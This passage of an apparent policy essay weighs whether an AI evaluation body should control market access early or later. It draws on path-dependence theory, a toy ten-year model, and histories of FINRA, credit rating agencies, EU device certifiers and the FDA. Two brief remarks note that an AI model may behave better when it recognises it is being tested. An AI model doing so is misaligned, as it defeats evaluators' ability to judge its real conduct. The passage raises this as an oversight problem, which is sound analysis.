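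Precedents would make standards easier to loosen than to tighten. If the body cleared a model that completed 25 of 100 simulated break-ins, the next lab whose model scored 25 would expect the same treatment and might sue if it didn't get it. Nobody would have much reason to sue if the body raised the limit to 30.

Statutory definitions are harder still to change. Only Congress could lower FRONTIER's computing threshold, for example.

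Other institutions would adapt to the body too. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, describes how new railways nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. If insurers, hospitals and foreign governments came to rely on the body's certificates, changing what a certificate meant would disrupt all of them.

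Pierson adds political authority, a cause that Arthur's technologies lack. People who hold it can use it to rewrite the rules in their favour, so a small early advantage can grow. For example, a lab with a seat on the body's board could vote on how the body chooses future board members.

These forces would affect some parts of the body more than others. Tests go out of date faster than boards, funding rules and terms of access. The body could replace all its tests within three years and still depend on the labs to help write the new ones.

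Pierson thinks path dependence is often stronger in politics than in markets. A bad regulator rarely has a competitor that can take its customers, and outsiders struggle to tell how well it is doing. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend political capital on a Social Security shortfall expected in 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem." Politicians who tried to reform an AI evaluation body would likewise have to fight the labs now for benefits that might arrive after they had left office.

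Governments can sometimes force everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric units. But Pierson points out that the costs of that switch were fairly low and the main difficulty was coordination. Changing the format of a safety report is a similar problem. Taking board seats away from the labs would involve more than coordination, because the labs would lose something they wanted to keep.

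### How often does lock-in do harm?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue that people draw large conclusions from path dependence too easily. They distinguish three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third degree, people miss a better option that was both known and feasible. They argue that the first two are common but the third is very hard to establish.

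Critics call the evidence about QWERTY "highly problematic". *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) finds that the layout was a highly efficient answer to the needs and technical problems of its time. So QWERTY, the most famous example of harmful lock-in, may not be an example of it. David himself argues, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, that a process can be path dependent without any market failure.

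Liebowitz and Margolis also insist that the cost of switching must be counted. Suppose five labs would each have to spend $30 million to adapt to better tests, for a total of $150 million. If the public would gain only $100 million, the body should keep the old tests, even if everyone regrets choosing them. If the public would gain $500 million, the switch is worth making, and the government could reimburse the labs in full and still leave the public $350 million better off. If the body kept the old tests anyway, Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why nobody had arranged such a deal.

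In a market, somebody who spotted such a gain could often make money by arranging the switch. In politics, George Stigler's point about inattentive voters applies, because a gain of $500 million is only about $1.50 for each American, while each lab has $30 million at stake. Pierson makes a similar reply to Liebowitz and Margolis, arguing that people who build public institutions have no real equivalent of the patents and capital markets that reward foresight in business.

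In *Path Dependence* (1998), Margolis and Liebowitz say that claims that private markets get locked into inferior options lack empirical support, but that less is known about lock-in outside those markets. Their criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust analogies between keyboards and regulators, but it doesn't show that a bad regulator would be easy to fix.

### Slow repairs

A body could also improve without dramatic reform. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* gives the example of the House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. British governments instead cut its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members around 2000. By 2006 the Lords, once an assembly of aristocrats, had become a defender of civil liberties.

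Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four kinds of gradual change, and each could happen to an AI evaluation body.

| Kind of change | What happens | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| **Displacement** | New rules replace the old ones | Congress replaces private verifiers with government testers |
| **Layering** | Legislators add new rules beside the old ones | The body keeps the labs' tests but must add held-out tests |
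| **Drift** | The rules stay the same while conditions change | Cheaper training lets dangerous models fall below a fixed computing threshold |
| **Conversion** | Officials apply the same rules in a new way | The body reads a duty to consult the labs as a duty to inform them |

Mahoney and Thelen expect layering and drift more than displacement where opponents have many chances to block a reform, as they do in Congress. Layering would help a dependent body if the new tests gradually came to matter more than the old ones. Drift would probably hurt it, because opponents of an update would only have to do nothing.

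Their most encouraging case for an early mandate is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 to deal with workplace discrimination. The law's opponents had made it extremely weak. But the commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts interpreted the law so broadly that the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world.

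An AI evaluation body might not have such helpful allies. Victims of discrimination can sue, but a wrongly cleared model may not have harmed anyone yet, and the safety nonprofits best placed to campaign for a stricter body depend on the labs for access. The House of Lords also took most of a century to change, and an AI body that improved that slowly would miss most of the models it was meant to examine.

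### Collingridge's dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control". Society can't predict a new technology's effects, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

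Advocates of an early mandate can apply this to AI and argue that governments should act before businesses and hospitals depend on dangerous models. Supporters of waiting can apply it to the evaluation body, which Congress can shape most easily before it exists. But Congress will learn which design works only after labs, auditors and officials have adapted to the one it chose.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma is real but less severe than it sounds. Rich countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started cleaning them up, but regulators did eventually bring the pollution under control, partly because they understood the pollutants. They knew much less about how a nuclear or aviation disaster might unfold. But they had more control over those technologies, because competent organisations ran a fairly small number of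 facilities or used highly standardised designs, and almost everyone accepted the need for several layers of protection.

The article puts AI in a harder group, with technologies so diffuse that a single name covers many different risks. Frontier models are a partial exception because a handful of labs build most of them in large data centres, so a regulator has something definite to inspect before release. The regulator loses that advantage once a lab publishes a model's weights.

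Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that people could easily correct, because he doubted that they would ever get much better at prediction. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objects that this is expensive, since somebody has to pay for monitoring and for the errors made before the correction. If Congress could easily rewrite an evaluation body's rules, labs would also hesitate to invest in complying with them, because the rules might not last.

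### An advisory body can get stuck too

Waiting to give the body control of market access doesn't avoid lock-in, because the same forces could keep an advisory body advisory. If the labs' planned Standards Authority opened in 2027, companies would pay for its audits and customers would start asking for its certificates. Politicians who disliked regulation could point to it as proof that no law was needed. The accounting committee in Stavros Gadinis's example took about 25 years to reform.

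Expectations would make an early design even harder to change. If everyone assumed the body would never get binding power, good testers would look for more important jobs and labs would see little reason to prepare for its reviews. The body would then look too weak to trust with power, even if it had started out well.

A body that controls market access would probably attract stronger defenders than an advisory body, because the labs would have to spend money to satisfy it and could not ignore it. That would make a badly designed one harder to reform. But it could use its binding power to demand better access to the labs, whereas an advisory body might have to wait for Congress to pass a second law. Both sides can therefore argue that the other's design would be hard to change, so the comparison depends on which body is more likely to stay flawed and how much harm it would do if it did.

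### A ten-year model

A simple calculation with invented numbers can help compare the two risks. Suppose one dangerous model arrives each year and a body needs three years to become independent. Advice leads labs to hold back 15% of dangerous models, a dependent gate stops 30%, and an independent gate stops 70%. The totals below are the expected number of dangerous models stopped over ten years under each route.

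| Route | Years 1–3 | Years 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early gate becomes independent** | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 | 5.8 |
| **Early gate stays dependent** | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 | 3.0 |
| **Deferred gate gains power** | 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 | 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 | 5.35 |
| **Deferred gate never gains power** | 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 | 7 × 0.15 = 1.05 | 1.5 |

Let *L* be the chance that an early gate stays dependent. Staying dependent lowers its total by 2.8, from 5.8 to 3.0, so its expected total is 5.8 − 2.8*L*. Let *W* be the chance that a deferred gate never gains power. Never gaining power lowers its total by 3.85, from 5.35 to 1.5, so its expected total is 5.35 − 3.85*W*.

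The early mandate does better when 5.8 − 2.8*L* is greater than 5.35 − 3.85*W*, which simplifies to *L* < 0.161 + 1.375*W*.

If Congress were certain to hand over the power on time, *W* would be zero, and the early mandate would be the better choice only if the chance of the body staying dependent on the labs were below about 16%. If *W* were 20%, the early mandate would be better as long as that chance were no higher than 44%. If *W* were above 61%, it would be better even if the body were certain to stay dependent.

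The early mandate is also the better choice whenever *L* and *W* are equal. They might well be close, because labs with enough influence to keep a gate dependent could probably keep an advisory body powerless too. With these numbers, supporters of waiting have to show that an early gate is considerably more likely to get stuck than a deferred one.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each percentage is the highest *L* at which the early mandate still wins.

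| Assumption | *W* = 0 | *W* = 20% | *W* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original numbers** | 16% | 44% | 71% |
| **Independence takes four years on both routes** | 25% | 53% | 80% |
| **Binding power cuts the early gate's wait to two years** | 27% | 51% | 75% |
| **Bodies that get stuck recover after year six** | 38% | 65% | 93% |
| **The model runs for 20 years** | 7% | 34% | 62% |
| **A dependent gate stops 15%, the same as advice** | 0% | 20% | 40% |
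| **A dependent gate is worse than advice, at 10%** | Never wins | 15% | 33% |

A longer period favours waiting, because the early gate's head start lasts only three years while lock-in lasts for the rest of the period. The possibility of slow repairs, which Mahoney and Thelen emphasise, favours the early mandate. But the value of a dependent gate matters most. If such a gate is no better than advice at stopping dangerous models, the early mandate is better only when *L* is smaller than *W*, so the argument from equal chances no longer supports it.

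The model leaves out false reassurance. If official clearances made customers less careful, as in the earlier example, the last row might be more accurate than the first.

It also leaves out the harm from delaying safe models. In the earlier example, a gate wrongly stopped 3.8 safe models a year, so starting three years sooner would mean about 11 more mistaken stops. Whether the extra protection justifies these stops depends on how long each one lasts.

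The model treats every year alike, although the risk will probably change. The 16% limit would double to 32% if twice as many dangerous AI models arrived in each of the first three years as in later ones, and fall to 8% if half as many did. The model also treats an AI model that helps someone steal credit card numbers the same as one that helps start a pandemic.

*L* and *W* also depend partly on how Congress writes the law. *W* would be much higher if a deferred mandate needed a second vote, with 60 senators in favour, than if it took effect automatically. *L* would be higher if an early mandate gave the labs permanent board seats than if it kept them off the board from the start.

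## What happened when industry-funded gatekeepers controlled other markets?

No independent AI evaluation body controls market access yet, so nobody can measure how likely one given that power early would be to stay dependent on the labs. But governments have given power over other markets to private bodies funded by fees from the firms they judged. These include the American brokers' association that became FINRA, the credit rating agencies, and Europe's private certifiers of medical devices. Each held its power for more than 20 years before a major reform.

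| | Brokers' association (NASD, now FINRA) | Credit rating agencies | European device certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power began** | 1939 | 1975 | 1990s |
| **Who pays** | Member firms | Companies that sell the bonds | Device makers |
| **Who judged** | Committees of member firms | The agency's analysts | A certifier the maker chose |
| **What failed** | Nasdaq dealers overcharged investors | Risky mortgage securities got top grades | A certifier missed a breast implant fraud |
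| **Main reform** | 1996 | 2010 | 2017, in force from 2021 |
| **Years from power to reform** | 57 | 35 | More than 20 |

### The association that regulated its own stock market

The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers regulate themselves under SEC supervision in the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade shares directly instead of through an exchange. A year later the industry set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Federal law required NASD to be able to enforce the securities laws and its own rules, but did not require it to be independent of its members. Its by-laws guaranteed members a majority on its board.

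In 1971 NASD opened Nasdaq, an electronic market that it both owned and regulated. Nasdaq relied on market makers, dealers who offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The difference, called the spread, is income for the dealer and a cost to the investor. People from market-making firms held most of the seats on Nasdaq's board and on the committees that ran NASD's disciplinary process.

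In August 1996, after a long investigation, the SEC reported that dealers had widely followed a convention of quoting many shares only in even eighths of a dollar, such as $20¼ or $20½ but never $20⅜. That kept the narrowest spread at 25 cents instead of 12.5 cents, so an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at once would lose $250 instead of $125. Dealers who offered better prices sometimes got phone calls complaining about it, or found that others wouldn't trade with them. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, but the convention often raised investors' costs.

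NASD had evidence of the convention by 1990. In 1993 *Forbes* reported the complaining calls, and a senior NASD executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true." NASD did not investigate. When two economists published a study in 1994 suggesting tacit collusion, NASD publicly denied the problem and commissioned research to discredit them. At least one of its contracts with an outside economist let NASD block publication by paying $1,000.

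NASD disciplined firms unevenly. Dealers have to honour the prices they display, and complaints that they had not done so were common. Between 1991 and 1994, NASD brought only six formal cases over this against members of the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the industry's largest firms. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was worried.

NASD was much stricter with smaller firms that traded through an automatic system for small orders, which the market makers disliked. A New York committee, made up largely of people from market-making firms, encouraged close scrutiny of applicants who seemed likely to use the system. Some applications stalled, and some new members had to accept restrictions that NASD's own rules didn't allow. Incumbents were keeping rivals out, much as Stigler had predicted, although the SEC did not rule on any individual application.

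NASD also called regulation "customer service" and asked member firms to rate its examiners. The ratings gave examiners an incentive to please the firms they inspected, even without bribes.

### How the reform came about

The SEC opened its formal inquiry in autumn 1994. Its staff subpoenaed thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls from dealers and took testimony from traders and NASD officials. The investigation lasted 19 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*. The newspaper had published its own series on the dealers in October 1994. NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings.

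By then NASD had given people from outside the industry a majority on its board and put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries. Under the settlement, it brought in professional hearing officers to preside over disciplinary cases, ended the member committees' power to veto a prosecution, and committed $100 million over about five years to surveillance and enforcement. It sold Nasdaq over the following decade.

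The SEC accepted part of the blame. A 1963 study by its staff had described dealers ignoring their quoted prices, sharing customers' information and letting committees set wide spreads. The SEC responded with new rules on quotes and trade reporting, but in 1996 it was still describing many of the same practices. Its limited powers explain some of the delay. Until 1975 it could do little about a failing association except write rules itself or end the association's registration, and it seldom went that far. If the supervisor of an AI evaluation body only had the power to abolish it, the result would probably be the same.

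### FINRA today

NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA's by-laws (*Composition and Qualifications of the Board*) require more public governors than industry governors. The board has 11 public seats, ten industry seats and one for the chief executive, so the public governors hold exactly half of the votes.

A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a broker, but may have had one earlier. The current 11 include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and several former regulators. The board appoints them. *FINRA Governance Review*, published by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, objects that public governors often come from long careers in the industry and that advocates for investors rarely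 get a seat. The Council on Foreign Relations piece describes a related worry as "composition drift". Under a similar rule, retired lab executives could fill the public seats on an AI body.

FINRA's funding is better protected, because a broker that dislikes an examination can't respond by paying less. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), it had operating revenue of $1,663 million in 2025, 60% of it from regulatory fees. The main fees depend on trading volume and firms' income, and FINRA has to file any change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. FINRA also has reserves, which earned $222 million in 2025. But its board gave member firms $150 million in rebates that year.

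It is hard to say how well the reformed body works. The SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, according to *Securities Regulation* (2024) by the GAO, Congress's auditor. But the SEC refused to publish what it had told FINRA to change, as Financial Planning's *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again* reports. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that FINRA's disciplinary cases fell by 22% to 431 in 2025. The fall could mean that brokers behaved better or that FINRA investigated less thoroughly.

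Some politicians want to get rid of FINRA. A House bill would move its powers to the SEC, but the bill has made little progress since April 2025. In The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, the head of a financial technology company says brokers and advisers would prefer to answer to the SEC because it has fewer rules. If he is right, FINRA is at least less comfortable for the industry than NASD was for the market makers. The article also raises the question of whether the SEC, which lost hundreds of employees last year, could take over the work.

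### What an AI body without an SEC would lack

The SEC can approve, edit or veto FINRA's rules, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) explains. It can also investigate and punish FINRA. In the 1990s the power to investigate and punish mattered more, because NASD, FINRA's predecessor, had for years avoided conducting its own investigation. If the labs' planned Standards Authority went easy on its founders, nobody would have a comparable legal right to investigate it.

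It would also lack protection from antitrust law. Congress authorised NASD, whereas competing labs that set up a body and let it delay a rival's product could face charges of running a cartel. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) concludes that even a body founded by the industry would need a law for this reason. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* expects self-regulation to become a main form of US AI governance and treats antitrust as the central legal limit on it.

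Supervision makes the body slower, though. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The Cato Institute argues that closer government supervision of a private regulator adds approvals and appeals, which having a private regulator was partly meant to avoid. The ruling was preliminary, and expelling a broker is harsher than holding a model back for a month. Still, a private AI body might have to wait for a government official's approval before it could block a release, even in an emergency.

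Supporters of the FINRA model accept the need for supervision. An article in Lawfare notes that American financial regulators have used supervised self-regulation for nearly a century, and that every major frontier lab except xAI already belongs to the same industry forum, which could serve as a starting point. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws a more cautious lesson from finance, that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

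FINRA is also an odd model for a body that would control which AI systems reach the market. It licenses brokers, examines firms and punishes misconduct, but it doesn't test each share before the public can buy it.

### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings, but it counted only ratings from agencies it recognised as nationally accepted. It first recognised Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, the three that investors already used. Other regulators wrote ratings into their own rules. A company could still sell a bond without a rating, but many banks, insurers and funds could not easily buy it. The agencies therefore controlled part of the market, even though they had no legal power to block a sale.

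By then the agencies had been rating bonds for decades, and investors had paid them for most of that time. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share the manuals they used to buy. Regulators gave the agencies power just after the agencies had become financially dependent on the issuers they rated. An inspector who certified S&P as independent in 1973 would have been right, but the certificate would have been out of date before the new rule arrived. Delaying an AI body's mandate until it is independent has the same weakness if somebody checks its independence only once.

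Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which allowed an unusually clean test. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general change in bond quality can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

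Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, roughly as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The higher ratings lowered the interest on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

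*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the rise in ratings more favourably, as a sign that they contained better information. After the switch, the agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company that pays for its rating may also share more financial information with the agency. A lab that paid its evaluator might likewise give it more access. The evaluator might then judge most models more accurately but still favour the lab in close cases.

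Raters can also be biased when the users of ratings pay them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which people acting as raters favored the positions their investor clients held, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. If hospitals and banks paid for AI evaluations, they might not want a bad verdict on a model they had already built into their systems.

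The best-known failure came with the financial crisis of 2008. The rating agencies had given top grades to securities built from risky home loans, then had to downgrade huge numbers of them as borrowers defaulted. The official inquiry concluded that the issuers' payments to the agencies had seriously undermined the ratings. There had been warnings in 2001 and 2002. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* reports that the three big agencies kept Enron and WorldCom at investment grade, the safer half of the scale, until days before they filed for bankruptcy. The agencies did the same with Lehman Brothers in 2008.

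In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and use other measures of credit risk. Ratings were convenient and regulators had no obvious substitute, so the work was slow, and the SEC was still removing them from its trading rules in 2023. Congress also let issuers keep paying the agencies that rated their securities. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to the issuers of complex securities, an idea close to Anthropic's proposal for assigning evaluators at random. But the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never adopted the scheme.

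### Breast implants and a shortage of certifiers

Of the three, Europe's system for medical devices is the closest to a gate for AI models. Except for the simplest products, a manufacturer can't sell a device in the European Union without a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national government has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was for many years one of the largest makers of silicone breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors found that it had been filling implants with industrial-grade silicone. Health authorities' advice to patients ranged from careful monitoring to preventive removal, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. PIP closed and its owner went to prison.

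The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality management system, mainly by checking the company's procedures and documents. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. An audit of whether a lab follows its own safety framework has the same weakness, and so does a test that a model can recognise.

Patients then tried to hold the certifier responsible. In February 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers, known as notified bodies, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they saw signs that a device broke the rules. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) notes that the court clarified the certifier's role more than it settled whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

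German courts rejected the claims in more than 240 decisions, the last in September 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). The company maintains that no notified body could have detected the fraud. French courts disagreed with one another. Medtech Insight's *French court clears notified body in PIP breast implant case* (2015) reported that one court cleared the company in July 2015, but several appeal courts reached very different results in 2021, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). Thirteen years after the fraud came to light, lawyers were still arguing over what a certifier owed to patients. A law on AI evaluators could settle the equivalent question in advance.

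The EU responded by adopting a much stricter regulation in April 2017. Notified bodies had to reapply for approval and make unannounced visits to factories. Annex VII of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) also requires them to have documented procedures for every step of an assessment, from the first contact with a manufacturer to surveillance after approval.

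The reform improved the certifiers but left too few of them. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, very few bodies had been approved under it. The workload had also grown because devices already on sale needed new certificates, and many manufacturers were unprepared. In a later proposal to revise the rules, the European Commission (2025) recalled that bottlenecks had put critical devices at risk of disappearing from the market.

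By early 2023 the EU had 36 approved bodies, and it dropped the original deadline of May 2024. Manufacturers that met certain conditions got until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. So some devices may stay on sale under the old, weaker certificates until 18 years after the PIP fraud came to light. The number of approved bodies has since risen to 51.

In a shortage, the legislature relaxed the rule and let existing products stay on the market. This was reasonable, because patients would otherwise have lost devices they needed. An AI law would raise the same problem for models already on sale. If every hospital used a model that no evaluator had had time to review, Congress would probably extend the deadline too.

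### What carries over to AI

The gatekeepers became more independent only after a scandal, and only because someone with legal power forced them to. NASD knew about its dealers' convention for years and did nothing until outsiders investigated. An AI body that took as long as these gatekeepers to become more independent would stay dependent for all ten years covered by the earlier model.

But no government in these cases waited until the gatekeeper was independent before giving it power, so the cases can't show that waiting would have worked better. They also can't show that investors and patients would have been safer with no gatekeeper at all.

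Several differences make the AI case harder. FINRA has about 3,200 member firms, so the average member supplies 0.03% of its regulatory fees. With five frontier labs the average would be 20%, and losing any one of them would noticeably reduce the body's income. Financial gatekeepers' errors are also easier to measure. Bonds default every year, which allowed researchers to check how accurate ratings had been, though Jiang and colleagues published their finding 38 years after S&P changed its fees. An AI body might go a decade without seeing a catastrophe and learn little from that about its error rate. Outsiders would also find it harder to check an AI body's work, because its evaluations could produce information that is itself a national security asset. No FINRA examination has ever done that, according to a Council on Foreign Relations publication.

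Other differences would make AI evaluation easier to oversee. Inspectors would watch a handful of labs instead of thousands of device makers. Two evaluators with different funding could also test the same model, so researchers could repeat the comparison between Moody's and S&P without waiting decades for the data. The labs might not welcome a second test, but a law could require it.

### The cases people remember

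These gatekeepers are famous partly because they failed. If ten out of 100 industry-funded gatekeepers failed badly enough to cause an official inquiry, someone who studied only the inquiries would find a failure rate of 100% instead of the true 10%. Manufacturers have paid Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products since the 1890s, and few people outside the trade have had a reason to read about it.

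The bias also hides failures, because a gatekeeper that quietly favours its clients may never cause a scandal. S&P's higher ratings in the 1970s went unnoticed until someone compared the two agencies' ratings bond by bond. A fair count would follow every industry-funded gatekeeper that governments empowered in a given period, such as the 1990s, including those nobody has investigated.

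## Did government gatekeepers become independent after they gained power?

Most current bills would put a government agency in charge of AI releases, so the history of private gatekeepers is only part of the evidence. If gaining power makes a gatekeeper more capable, as advocates of an early mandate claim, agencies should have become more skilled and independent after Congress gave them control of a market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did become far more skilled. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had expertise from the start but also had to promote the industry it regulated. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Dario Amodei's model for AI regulation, had both power and expertise but still came to rely on a manufacturer's staff.

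| | FDA (medicines) | AEC (nuclear reactors) | FAA (aircraft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power began** | 1938 | 1954 | 1958 |
| **Skill at the start** | A small agency, new to approving drugs | Eight years in charge of the government's nuclear work | Took over an existing certification system |
| **Tie to industry** | Companies run the drug trials and, since 1992, pay fees | A duty to promote nuclear power | Manufacturers' employees approve designs |
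| **What went wrong** | Ineffective drugs reached the market | Critics found the safety rules too weak | The FAA missed flaws in the Boeing 737 MAX |
| **Main reform** | 1962 | 1974 | 2020 |
| **Years from power to reform** | 24 | 20 | 62 |

### The FDA's first gate

The government's drug office began as a "one-man operation" shortly before the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, according to FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. For three decades it mostly dealt with mislabelled or adulterated products already on sale. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking elixir sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

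The law gave the FDA weak control over market access. A manufacturer's application took effect automatically unless the agency intervened within 60 days, an FDA history explains. The agency received more than 1,200 applications in the first year, according to PharmTech, or over 20 a week. By 1962 the total had reached about 13,000, according to PharmExec.

The American AI Security Act has much the same rule for the NSA's 30-day reviews of AI models. Such a rule can work if the reviewer is good. In the early 1960s the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already in use in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Oldham Kelsey, whom it had recently hired. She had a doctorate in pharmacology and had studied embryology, and she wanted hard data showing that the drug was safe, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). She refused to approve it. Thalidomide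 caused birth defects in thousands of babies in Western Europe, and it would have gone on sale in the United States by default if the FDA had not objected.

But the 1938 law only required drugs to be safe, which let many ineffective drugs onto the market. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and required the FDA to actively approve each drug before anyone could sell it. The agency then had to go back and remove ineffective drugs from the market. A body that approved AI models under a narrow standard would also have to revisit its approvals when the standard improved, but it couldn't remove an open model from circulation.

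### How the FDA gained its expertise

*Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, is probably the best evidence that power can produce capacity. According to a former FDA employee who reviewed the book for Asterisk, Carpenter distinguishes three kinds of power. The agency can order a company to act, such as by recalling a product, it can keep a drug off the market, and it can define the basic terms of drug development, which Carpenter calls conceptual power.

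The FDA built its conceptual power by deciding what evidence it would accept, though no law explicitly gave it that power. It set out the phases of clinical trials, made randomised trials common, and defined "safety" and "efficacy". Pharmacology became an essential part of drug development because the FDA demanded it, and companies made the departments that dealt with regulators central to their organisations. The FDA therefore increased the supply of expertise both inside and outside the agency.

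Some of this happened before the 1962 law. In 1955 the FDA turned down a cancer drug called Hepasyn, reasoning that a drug for a serious disease wasn't safe if nobody had shown that it worked. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, another review of Carpenter's book, describes how the agency also used new rules in the 1950s to extend its control over drug labels.

Reason reports that over the same period the American Medical Association lost its position as the leading source of information on drug safety and eventually stopped awarding its voluntary seal to drugs. This is only one case, but it fits the claim that expertise builds up in whichever body makes the binding decision.

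Carpenter's account also offers some support for waiting. The FDA had been asking for the power to approve drugs before the 1937 deaths, and after them it went to extraordinary lengths to get the elixir out of shops and medicine cabinets. In 1962 its reform bill was stuck in Congress until a Senate subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*. On both occasions the agency got more power after showing that it could use the power it had, so capacity led to power as well as resulting from it.

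The FDA also still depends on drug companies to run the trials and submit the results, so by a strict definition it lacks independent capacity 88 years after it gained control of the market. It can regulate them anyway because a company that withholds its data can't sell its drug. An AI body could likewise rely on evidence from the labs if they couldn't release models without providing it and the body's staff were good enough to spot weak evidence. Unlike a drug, however, an AI model might behave better because it has noticed that it is being tested.

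### The price of company money

The FDA became less financially independent long after it gained power. In 1992 it was short of money and under pressure to review drugs faster, so Congress let it charge companies that applied for approval. In return, the agency accepted deadlines of six months for priority drugs and 12 months for most others. Congress cut the 12-month deadline to ten months in 1997. The agency's target was to meet the deadlines for nine drugs in ten. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law required the FDA to meet them, but missing them put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk.

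The money bought the FDA a lot of capacity. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The former employee writing in Asterisk thinks the modern FDA is far better than the 1970s agency that many critics admire most, because it has more staff, reviews drugs faster and tells companies more clearly what it expects.

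But the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. The fees it collected from drug companies had raised suspicions that it was beholden to them. In 2004 it was also slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes.

By 2008, drug companies' fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. A single company can't punish the agency by refusing to pay. But Congress renewed the fee programme in 1997, 2002 and 2007, and the review deadlines came from agreements with the industry, so companies could bargain regularly. A compulsory levy on AI labs would give them less influence if it didn't expire every few years.

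### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

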